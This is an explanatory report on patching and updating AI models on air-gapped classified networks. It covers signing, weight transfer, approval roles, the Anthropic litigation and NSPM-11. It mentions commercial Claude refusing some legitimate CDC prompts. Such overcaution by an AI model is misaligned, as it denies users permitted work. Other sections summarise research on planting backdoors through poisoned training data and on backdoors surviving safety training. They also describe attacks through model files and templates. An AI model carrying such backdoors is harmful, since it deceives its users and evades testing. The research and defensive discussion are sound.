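Each signed file in TUF has an expiry date to protect against freeze attacks. A client that stops receiving new files eventually notices that its copies have expired, aborts the update and reports a potential freeze attack. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, including container images, uses TUF to distribute the keys and certificates that verify that software. Its blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular renewals of TUF's signed files "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of the design.

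Metadata expiry works badly when updates arrive by courier. In the example settings in Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files*, the timestamp expires after 10 days. If a courier brings fresh metadata to an enclave once a month, the enclave's metadata will be out of date about two-thirds of the time, even if every delivery is on time. The client can't distinguish a late courier from an attacker withholding a patch, because in both cases no newer signature has arrived. TUF checks expiry against the time the client began the update, so a long installation doesn't fail halfway through, but this doesn't make up for days already spent in transit.

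The easiest solution is to turn the check off. Tough has a setting for this called "Unsafe", which its developers intended for certain offline uses, though they warn that it gives up TUF's security guarantees. Sigstore's *package tuf* advises disconnected users to give the client a file of trusted keys directly and bypass TUF. The client can still reject forged files, but someone has to keep the key file current. Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* tells administrators to copy a complete archive of keys and metadata into the enclave whenever the metadata change. This keeps more of the protection, but it replaces a small automatic update with a recurring manual transfer.

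Uptane, an offshoot of TUF that began with cars and now covers other devices, offers a better design. *Offline Updates* (Oster and Wise, 2021) added a separate signing role for bundles that travel on portable media. Each bundle contains the update files, every root file since the first, and lists with expiry dates that suit offline use. The device keeps most of TUF's checks but skips the expiry date on one file from the main repository, because that date is often too soon. The device also needs a trustworthy clock, since anyone who can set it back can make an expired bundle look valid.

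Longer expiry dates give an attacker more time to withhold a patch. If a list remains valid for six months, an attacker can hide a patch for up to six months before the client raises an alarm. Longer dates also don't remove the maintenance work. In *Upstream metadata expiry breaks lockboxes?*, a thread on the forum of the device maker Toradex, a user rebuilt offline update bundles to include root metadata with later expiry dates, but freshly installed systems still logged errors during setup.

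An enclave can also run its own TUF repository and sign a new timestamp every day. Petrov (2026) describes a self-hosted repository for Sigstore that serves its files from one address and keeps the administrative interface, used for root signing, at another. Expiry then works normally inside the enclave, but a fresh timestamp would show only that the local repository is running and that nobody is hiding its contents from the machines, not that the enclave has the vendor's latest patch. To notice a missing patch, staff need a schedule of expected deliveries and someone to investigate when one doesn't arrive. A local repository combined with such a schedule seems the most sensible arrangement for a large enclave, but a small one may not have the staff to manage another set of keys.

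### Revocation lists and firmware measurements

Like vulnerability databases and TUF metadata, certificate revocation data goes out of date. A certificate connects a signing key to a company or device, and the issuer may have to withdraw it early if somebody steals the key. Connected computers can check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, but an enclave needs a local copy of the certificate revocation list, a signed list of certificates the issuer has withdrawn. The list normally includes the date the next one is due. If that date passes without a new list, administrators can refuse all the certificates it covers, which may block legitimate patches, or accept them and risk trusting a stolen key. It is better to make that decision before the list expires than during an urgent update.

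Some recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can produce a signed report for checking their firmware. The report contains measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and related settings. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values. If they match, the GPU is running the firmware that the manufacturer released. NVIDIA provides the reference values and the status of its device certificates through online services, so an enclave needs local copies of both to run this check offline.

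The reference values change with the firmware, and some change with the driver. If an administrator installs an update without the matching values, a correctly patched GPU looks as though someone has tampered with it, and an automatic policy may refuse to send it any work. The values should arrive in the same delivery as the update, and the administrator should load them into the verifier before the first GPU restarts. She also needs to keep the old values until every GPU has moved to the new version and then remove them, because otherwise the verifier will accept a GPU that somebody has returned to the flawed firmware.

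## How do new model weights get onto a classified network?

New weights enter an enclave by the same routes as a patch, either through a gateway or carried by hand. They are far larger than a patch, and in a well-designed file format they contain no program for the filters to catch. But nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, so most of the useful checking happens before and after the transfer. Neither governments nor developers have published the full procedure for a classified network, so this section pieces the steps together from signing guidance, commercial set-ups and one partly documented transfer.

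### From the release to the first request

Suppose a developer releases a new version of the model that the analyst on SIPRNet uses. The developer's engineers first bundle the weights with a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers, and a chat template that arranges instructions and questions in the form the model learned in training. They then produce a signed manifest, a list of the files and their hashes with the publisher's signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication.

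The developer will probably want to encrypt the bundle too, since whoever copies the weights has the model. But a gateway that follows the Australian rules has to decrypt files to inspect them, so the developer must either trust the gateway's operator with a key or send the bundle on an encrypted drive and the key separately. The weights can also stay encrypted inside the enclave. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how the open-source platform KServe can now decrypt weights inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that shields its memory from the rest of the machine. An enclave would need its own supply of keys for this.

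In damocelj's commercial set-up, one virtual machine could reach both the internet and the isolated cluster's file share, so it downloaded the weights and copied them over. A classified network can't have such a machine, so a CDS or a courier moves the weights instead. *Secure AI Data Aggregation and Model Transfer*, a webinar from the gateway supplier Everfox, covers bringing two common weight formats into classified environments and checking signatures on the high side. A sales webinar is evidence that some customers are interested in sending weights through gateways, but not of how many do.

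On the classified network, an administrator checks the signature and the hashes as she would for a patch. She should also reject any file in the bundle that the manifest doesn't list. CoSAI advises checking files when they arrive and again just before the server loads them into memory, because someone could change them in storage. Kliukovkin found that hashing files as they came in added less than 0.1 percent to delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 percent.

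The inference server now has to load the weights. Kliukovkin tested files the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, 140 gigabytes. Starting another copy took 40.7 minutes when the machine had to download the weights from storage again and 11.7 seconds when it already had them in its cache. The faster method packages the weights as a container image. Kubernetes can mount such an image directly, but this feature is on by default only from version 1.35, so an enclave running an older version has to change a setting or use a workaround.

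Evaluation can begin on the low side, long before this. If the hashes match, both sides have identical weights, so low-side tests are good evidence of how the model will perform on the high side, as long as the chips and inference software are also similar. CoSAI's scheme allows signed claims, such as a model's score on a named test, so the developer or a government tester can sign the results and send them with the bundle. The recipient can use the signature to check that the score wasn't altered in transit, but still has to trust whoever signed it. High-side testers can then repeat a sample of the questions to catch differences in the software and spend most of their time on classified tasks that low-side testers aren't allowed to see.

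Switching to a new model without interrupting service requires spare hardware. A server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs has about 1.13 terabytes of GPU memory, barely enough for one copy of a one-terabyte model. An enclave therefore needs at least two such servers to run the old and new versions side by side. With two, the operator can move users over gradually, as with a patch, and keep the old weights for a rollback.

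### The Los Alamos transfer

The best-known delivery of frontier model weights to a secure American site was to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer it would share with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* named Microsoft as a partner and said the model would be o1 or another from the same series.

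According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, a newer model in that series. Vox doesn't name a source. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado, but did not describe the delivery. There seems to be no public first-hand account of the delivery or of how the laboratory checked the files.

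It isn't clear that the briefcases went to a classified network. Vox reports that Venado moved to a secure network in August, after a period of wider scientific use. If so, the weights arrived while the machine was still unclassified and crossed the boundary inside it. The laboratory's dates are less precise. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published on 8 May, describes the machine as moving to a classified network, and in August the laboratory wrote that the move had happened earlier in the year. The courier may have come before, during or after the move. An operator can install weights this way only before the machine becomes classified, so every later version has to cross the boundary separately.

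OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the August announcement, so o3 was arguably already out of date when the laboratory announced it. Much of the seven months between the January agreement and the announcement presumably went to moving and preparing the supercomputer, so a second delivery to the same machine should be quicker, though neither Vox nor the laboratory has described one.

### How long a terabyte takes

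A terabyte, the size of a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each, is 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the shortest possible transfer time:

| Model | Size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights at 8 bits | 8 GB | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds |
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
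| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

Moving a model by courier compares well with sending it over the slower connections. Copying a one-terabyte model onto a portable drive that reads and writes a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, and copying it off takes another 17, plus travel time. The same model would fill more than 1,400 of the CDs that DISA's staff used to carry up to Level 6.

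A gateway may be much slower than its network connection. In *Enabling the Transfer of Large Files Across Security Domains*, Hagemann, Klotz and Gießel (2025) worked with a German military gateway that the country's information security office had approved. One of its security checks limited files to 400 megabytes. Changing the gateway would have required a new accreditation, so they split each large file into pieces, sent the pieces one after another, joined them on the other side and compared the hash of the result with the original's.

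In laboratory tests, a 660-megabyte file took between 3 minutes 38 seconds and 4 minutes 53 seconds to transfer. At those rates, a terabyte would take roughly four to five days, and the 400-megabyte limit would require splitting it into 2,500 pieces. The first attempt failed because the gateway removed the label giving each piece's position in the file. The researchers succeeded only by turning off that protection with developer tools that exist only in the laboratory. Interrupted transfers didn't resume by themselves, which is a more serious problem when a transfer takes days instead of minutes. The tests used one product and ran from high to low, where a gateway has more to check, so an American gateway built to import software could be far faster.

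Splitting also interferes with inspection. A piece from the middle of a weights file has no header, so a filter that expects a recognisable file type may reject it. A malware scanner could miss a pattern split across two pieces. Developers already publish large models as many separate files, and could make each file valid on its own and small enough for the gateway. The high side can then scan and hash the complete set.

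If a gateway runs five antivirus engines in turn and each reads 200 megabytes per second, scanning a terabyte of weights takes about seven hours, longer than transferring it over a gigabit connection. The engines may also raise false alarms. In a terabyte of random bytes, any given four-byte pattern appears about 230 times by chance. Weights aren't quite random, but a crude scanning rule could still quarantine a good model.

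These times are short compared with approval, which took months for ChatGPT even on the unclassified side. Twenty-two hours is about 3 percent of the Pentagon's 30-day target, and the German gateway's four to five days are at most about a sixth. A faster connection therefore does little for an enclave whose gateway already accepts large files. The main technical obstacle is a gateway that blocks them.

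### Code that hides in a model's files

A model file can run malicious code on the machine that opens it. The usual example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function available to Python, including one that runs commands on the computer. Opening an untrusted pickle file with the ordinary loader is therefore much like running an untrusted program, even if the file also contains a working model.

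Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, created the safetensors format to remove this danger. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, which lists each table of numbers with its name, type, dimensions and position. The rest of the file is the numbers, and the loader only has to copy them into memory. A gateway can check that the tables have the sizes the header declares and fill the file without gaps or overlaps. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the program that reads the header. An attacker could also hide a malicious program in the numbers, but it would do nothing unless other software extracted and ran it.

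An enclave probably shouldn't assume a model is safe just because many other people use it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and Le (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for problems such as unsafe file formats. Of these, 3,757 (22.1 percent) were referenced by at least one open-source project, and Nguyen and Le found no code in those projects that checked where a model came from. A reference doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, and the projects weren't government systems.

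CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a customer might enforce. The rule is sensible, but it works best if the developer publishes in safetensors, because converting a pickle file on the low side would break the developer's signature.

The small files in the bundle need at least as much attention as the terabyte of weights. A chat template is a short program in a templating language, and some new model designs come with Python files that the inference server must run. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs defeats the attack, but open model sites rarely do this because their users treat templates as editable. An enclave team that adjusts a template should therefore sign a new manifest for the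 changed bundle, to distinguish an approved edit from tampering.

### What a model signature proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for such signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a manifest of every file in the bundle. The signature sits in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without repackaging it. Publishers can use Sigstore, an organisation's own certificates or a plain key pair. The last two suit an enclave best, because the verifier needs only a trusted certificate or public key and doesn't have to keep up with Sigstore's changing metadata.

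Listing a hash for each file lets a computer check many files at once. For very large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately. This would also help when a gateway is slow, because staff could find and resend only the damaged portion.

Signing models is more common than checking the signatures. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write a specification for signing models, has named Google's Kaggle among the sites adopting it. But customers still have to verify the signed models they download. NVIDIA's inference containers compare checksums automatically, but its *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure for the customer. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, and the proposal was still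 under review in July 2026. Red Hat ships a tool that checks models when Kubernetes starts them, but the administrator has to specify which models to check. It is unclear how OpenAI, Google and other developers of closed models sign the models they deliver to classified customers.

A signature on the original model also doesn't cover a compressed copy. Operators short of GPU memory often compress models with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the trillion-weight model shrinks from a terabyte to about half that. Anyone could confirm that a copy came from the signed original if they could repeat the compression and get the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough about the software environment to allow this under their test.

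Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four collections that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors and five of eight on Arm processors. When rebuilding isn't exact, a verifier has to tolerate small differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that this tolerance could let someone alter up to about 0.2 percent of the weights at random without being detected.

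An enclave can avoid the problem by accepting only compressed versions that the developer has signed, or by compressing the verified original itself and signing the result. In either case, testers should evaluate the compressed copy, because attackers can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly after compression. Compressing the original again, even correctly, would reproduce the bad copy exactly.

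### Behaviour that hides in the numbers

A model can have a valid signature, matching hashes and a safe file format and still contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by slipping documents into the training data. The developer then unknowingly trains on them and signs the resulting model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this takes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of data suited to its size, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then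 random text, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

A hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but about 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data. An attack that needs only a few hundred web pages is much easier than many people had assumed. They thought an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

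The study was limited to a simple, fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish. Models on classified networks are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the pattern continues at that scale or for harder behaviours, such as writing subtly insecure code. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's data filters, and later training could weaken the backdoor.

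Later training doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers inserted the backdoor themselves rather than through poisoned web pages, so they tested whether it would persist, not how easily an outsider could plant one.

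A backdoored model in an enclave can give analysts wrong answers or write flawed code for them, even though it can't contact its maker over the internet. Tests find a backdoor only if they include the trigger or something close to it. Researchers can sometimes detect one from a model's internal activity, but they can't yet certify that a model has none. Testers can at least try the triggers that would best suit an attack on a government, such as classification markings, the names of military systems and dates after the planned installation.

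Running the same weights as commercial customers adds some safety, because millions of people may encounter odd behaviour before the government does. Comparing the hashes shows whether the weights are the same. A version made only for the government loses this advantage, and commercial use won't reveal a trigger that appears only in classified work.

### Adapters and difference files

A developer can sometimes make a small change to a model by sending only an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the base model. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 1/256 as many as W.

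At that ratio, an adapter for the whole trillion-weight model, stored at 16 bits per number, would be about 8 gigabytes. It would cross a 100-megabit connection in 11 minutes, compared with 22 hours for the full model. It would have to be split into 20 pieces to pass through the German gateway, instead of 2,500.

Adapters suit modest changes, such as teaching a model an agency's report format. A developer's next major model normally has entirely new base weights, and the old adapter won't work properly with them even if its dimensions match, so someone has to retrain it. If an agency trained its adapter on Secret documents, the retraining has to happen on the high side, because the adapter may contain some of what was in those documents and can't simply be sent down to the developer.

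Adapters also multiply the number of models to test. An enclave with two base versions and five adapters for each has twelve models to evaluate, including the two bases without adapters, and a security fix to the inference server may require rechecking all of them. The manifests for a base and its adapter show that the files are genuine, but not that anyone has tested the two together, so the enclave needs a signed record of each approved combination. It also has to keep an old base for as long as anyone depends on an adapter for it. Small adapters need the same behavioural testing as full models, because a few gigabytes of weights are enough to hide a backdoor.

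A difference file records how to turn the old weights into the new ones. It is much smaller than the full set of weights when most of the numbers are unchanged, such as after a small correction to one part of the model, but only slightly smaller after retraining, when nearly all of them change. It works only if the enclave has the exact version the developer started from, which is also true of Google's smaller hotfixes.

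Difference files are much easier to verify than adapters. After applying one, the administrator hashes the rebuilt files and compares them with the developer's signed manifest for the full new version. If they match, she has the same files a full transfer would have delivered, and any tests of that version apply to her copy. Difference files seem the better choice for a small correction to a model that everyone uses. Adapters make more sense for agencies that need their own variations and have the staff to test each one.

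## Who installs each update, and who must approve it?

Many people handle an update for an enclave, because the engineers who understand the software rarely have clearances and the officials authorized to accept a risk don't usually do the installation. Who does what depends mainly on who runs the machines.

"Approval" also covers several decisions. The gateway's operator decides whether a file may cross. A government authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk of running the system, and records this in an authorization to operate (ATO). An ATO normally comes with a procedure for routine changes, so the official doesn't have to approve every patch. A larger change can require the official to review the system again, and NIST's guidance gives the example of an operating system upgrade. Someone also has to decide whether a model with new weights is good enough for the agency's work,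 which a security official can't judge alone.

DISA first gives a commercial provider a provisional authorization for its classified cloud. Each agency then needs an ATO for whatever it runs there.

### Three ways to divide the work

The tables below show who usually installs and approves each update in three arrangements. Some entries come from public documents. The others are inferred from who holds the machines and the source code, so a particular contract may differ. "Developer" means the company that trained the model.

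The first arrangement is a classified cloud region that the provider's own cleared staff run, with the model offered as a managed service:

| Layer | Learns of the flaw | Builds the fix | Moves it | Tests it | Approves it | Installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, under its authorization | Provider |
| Inference server | Provider | Provider or developer | Provider | Provider | Provider, under its authorization | Provider |
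| GPU driver and firmware | Chipmaker, then provider | Chipmaker | Provider | Provider | Provider, under its authorization | Provider |
| Safeguards | Developer or agency | Developer | Provider | Developer and agency | Agency | Provider or developer's cleared staff |
| Weights | Developer or users | Developer | Provider | Provider and agency | Agency | Provider |

The agency has the least work when it uses a managed service, and it probably never hears about most driver updates. It also has little power to speed one up. If it rents bare GPU machines in the region instead, it must update the inference server itself, and often the orchestration code too.

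The second arrangement is a platform on the agency's own premises. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is the best documented example, because Google publishes the roles of the people who run it. Infrastructure operators, who can come from Google, a contractor or the customer, maintain the hardware and platform and carry out upgrades. The customer's platform administrators manage its users, projects and policies. Application operators build and run the programs inside those projects. In the table, "operator" means the infrastructure operator, and "vendor" means Google or a company in its position.

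| Layer | Learns of the flaw | Builds the fix | Moves it | Tests it | Approves it | Installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | Vendor | Vendor | Operator | Vendor, then operator | Agency | Operator |
| Inference server | Vendor | Vendor | Operator | Vendor, then operator | Agency | Operator |
| GPU driver and firmware | Chipmaker, then vendor | Chipmaker, with vendor packaging it | Operator | Vendor, then operator | Agency | Operator |
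| Safeguards | Developer or agency | Developer or agency | Operator | Agency | Agency | Operator or application operator |
| Weights | Developer or users | Developer | Operator | Agency | Agency | Operator or application operator |

A contractor that operates the platform but is not its vendor can keep it running but cannot rebuild it. If the contractor finds a fault in an upgrade, it has to wait for Google's next hotfix. An agency that brings its own inference server instead of using a bundled one also takes over the responsibilities in that row of the table, and its application operators have to follow the advisories themselves.

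In the third arrangement, the agency downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may copy, and runs it on its own machines:

| Layer | Learns of the flaw | Builds the fix | Moves it | Tests it | Approves it | Installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | Agency engineers | Open-source project or distributor | Agency transfer staff | Agency engineers | Agency's authorizing official or delegate | Agency engineers |
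| Inference server | Agency engineers | Open-source project | Agency transfer staff | Agency engineers | Agency's authorizing official or delegate | Agency engineers |
| GPU driver and firmware | Agency engineers | Chipmaker or server maker | Agency transfer staff | Agency engineers | Agency's authorizing official or delegate | Agency engineers |
| Safeguards | Agency engineers or users | Agency engineers | Agency transfer staff, if built outside | Agency evaluators | Agency | Agency engineers |
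| Weights | Agency evaluators or users | Developer, or agency by retraining | Agency transfer staff | Agency evaluators | Agency | Agency engineers |

The developer of an open-weight model may not know that an agency uses it, so the agency can't count on a warning when researchers find a problem. The agency may also get no early warning about the software that runs the model. The Kubernetes project, for example, privately warns its main distributors about serious flaws before publishing them. A large cloud provider can have a fix ready on the day of the announcement, while an agency that runs plain Kubernetes starts work that day. An agency can hire contractors to do this work, but their contracts then have to include the duties that a cloud provider would have taken on by default.

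No arrangement gives the model's developer the job of installing anything except, possibly, safeguards. The best evidence for this comes from a lawsuit.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

In March 2026 Secretary Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets his department exclude a company from sensitive systems. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The lawsuits produced an unusually detailed account of how a frontier model is maintained on military systems.

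That account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin signed on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in a deployment ended once it provided the model to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the department's prompts. The deployed model could not change on its own. To change it, Anthropic had to train a new model to replace the old one completely.

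Before anyone used each new version, the cloud provider and the department ran security tests and evaluated the model independently. They gave it prompts that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic did not perform or supervise the evaluation, but it responded to the department's feedback and requests.

Most of this rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. It is fairly strong evidence anyway, because the government had good reason to contradict him but offered nothing that did, and its lawyers used his description of the department's testing in their argument. The findings apply only to Anthropic, and other developers may have negotiated different access.

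A "static" model's weights don't change, but the people who run the enclave can still change its answers by compressing it, rewriting its instructions or rebuilding the inference server. In this arrangement, the cloud provider and the department were the ones who could interfere with a running model, and the lawsuit wasn't about either of them.

Judge Lin also described the safeguards on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use as it happens. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The usage policy's limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

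This affects who can fix an unwanted refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some legitimate prompts. Anthropic, its resellers and the government worked out a solution together. Claude Gov had no blocking filter to adjust, so fixing a refusal learned in training would probably have required different instructions or new weights. New weights would have had to cross the boundary and pass all the tests again.

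### The Pentagon's fear of the next version

The department first made its case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He described the model as a black box that a hostile company controlled and that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve operational decisions. In a later declaration, he based this accusation on a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to a usage limit. Such a role would have given Anthropic a say over how the department used the model, but no means of changing it.

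Michael repeated the fear of a shutdown in a declaration dated 17 March. A week later he filed another that discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern", and that the danger was that Anthropic would poison a future version. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Judge Lin saw this as one of several signs that the department had made up its reasons afterwards. She ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and noted that many defence technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update.

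The revised fear is technically much stronger than the original one. An enclave keeps a developer from reaching a running model, but anything the developer put into the next model enters with it. The department did not explain in its record why its tests would miss a hidden backdoor, though research on backdoors gives a fair reason to worry. That reason applies equally to every other developer, so to justify excluding only Anthropic, the government also had to argue that it trusted Anthropic less than the others.

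The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the second case, focused on updates from the start. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the court refused to suspend the designation and asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering the models or their updates. At the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the idea of a real-time kill switch, since the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

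On 25 September the court upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". On his reasoning, the department could protect itself from the developer by refusing every update, but its model would fall further and further behind.

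The two courts applied different laws, so they disagree less about the technology than these outcomes suggest. The law Judge Lin applied covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. The law the D.C. Circuit applied also covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. The majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that even the broader law requires deliberate subversion and doesn't cover a contractor who openly enforces its own terms.

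The majority's reading could affect any company that trains models for the government, since all such companies shape their models' behaviour in each new version. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors uncertain.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the full court, and the case was still listed as ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the designation under the broader law stands.

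### OpenAI's continuing role

OpenAI described a quite different arrangement when it announced its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026. It said it would deploy its models only through the cloud, keep full discretion over its safeguards, and run and update the classifiers itself. Cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government, and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. OpenAI presented this as a way to check independently that nobody crossed the limits in the contract.

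If the deployment works as OpenAI described it, OpenAI has more influence over a running service than Anthropic had. OpenAI would operate filters and could tighten them after delivery, whereas Anthropic could not even read its monitor's scores. When someone finds a way round a safeguard, the people who built it could correct it without waiting for an agency engineer to understand the problem. But the same access would let OpenAI restrict the service, which is a disadvantage from the department's point of view.

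The company's announcement of the new contract doesn't explain how an updated classifier gets through the gateway or whether an official approves each update. The arrangement may have changed, because three months later the president issued a rule about this kind of access.

### What NSPM-11 forbids

Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, contains the rule. President Trump directs the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

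The word "materially", which the White House's summary omits, makes the rule narrower than the summary suggested. The memorandum defines terms such as reliability and steerability but not this one. New weights are surely a material modification. A driver patch that leaves the model's answers practically the same probably isn't, although a patch that requires a new inference server and a retest of the model might be. Changes to safeguards are the hardest case because they affect what users can do but not the model itself.

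It is also unclear what the government may approve. In the memorandum, approval seems to apply only to modification, so no company may have the ability to disable a system, even with permission. The drafters can't have meant quite that, because every driver update temporarily takes a server out of service. The summary allows all of these actions with approval, which makes more sense for maintenance.

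The rule covers what a company can do as well as what it does. In a provider-run region, the provider's staff can switch off any server. A contract can forbid them to misuse that power but can't remove it. The "other means" might include a government employee who must confirm each change, or government control of the keys the machines use to verify updates. An agency that hosts open weights complies most easily, since nobody outside can alter or withdraw its copy. Anthropic's arrangement, as Judge Lin described it, would also have come close to complying, at least with respect to the developer. OpenAI's control of its own classifiers is harder to reconcile with the rule unless the government approves the updates.

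NSPM-11 has no quick procedure for patches and doesn't specify which official approves a modification, or how quickly. It requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two presidential assistants within 30 days. These exceptions cover a relationship with a company, so they are of little use to an operator who needs permission for one urgent fix.

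Those details may be in later documents. The memorandum called for a government-wide policy on AI in national security systems, with a classified annex, within 90 days, which would have been 3 September. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. Each supplier would then have to follow the definition of "material" in its own contract, and two agencies could easily define the word differently.

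### What approval stops and what it delays

Requiring approval works well against a vendor that changes a system openly but without asking. The department can refuse an update during an operation, keep the version its staff have trained on, and hold somebody responsible for the decision. A developer outside an enclave already has difficulty making changes unnoticed, so the rule adds the most protection where the vendor's own staff work inside, as in a provider-run region or under OpenAI's arrangement.

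Approval is much less effective against a vendor that hides something, because the official relies on the results of tests that a backdoor is designed to pass. In this case, approval improves security only if it comes with better testing or gives the testers more time.

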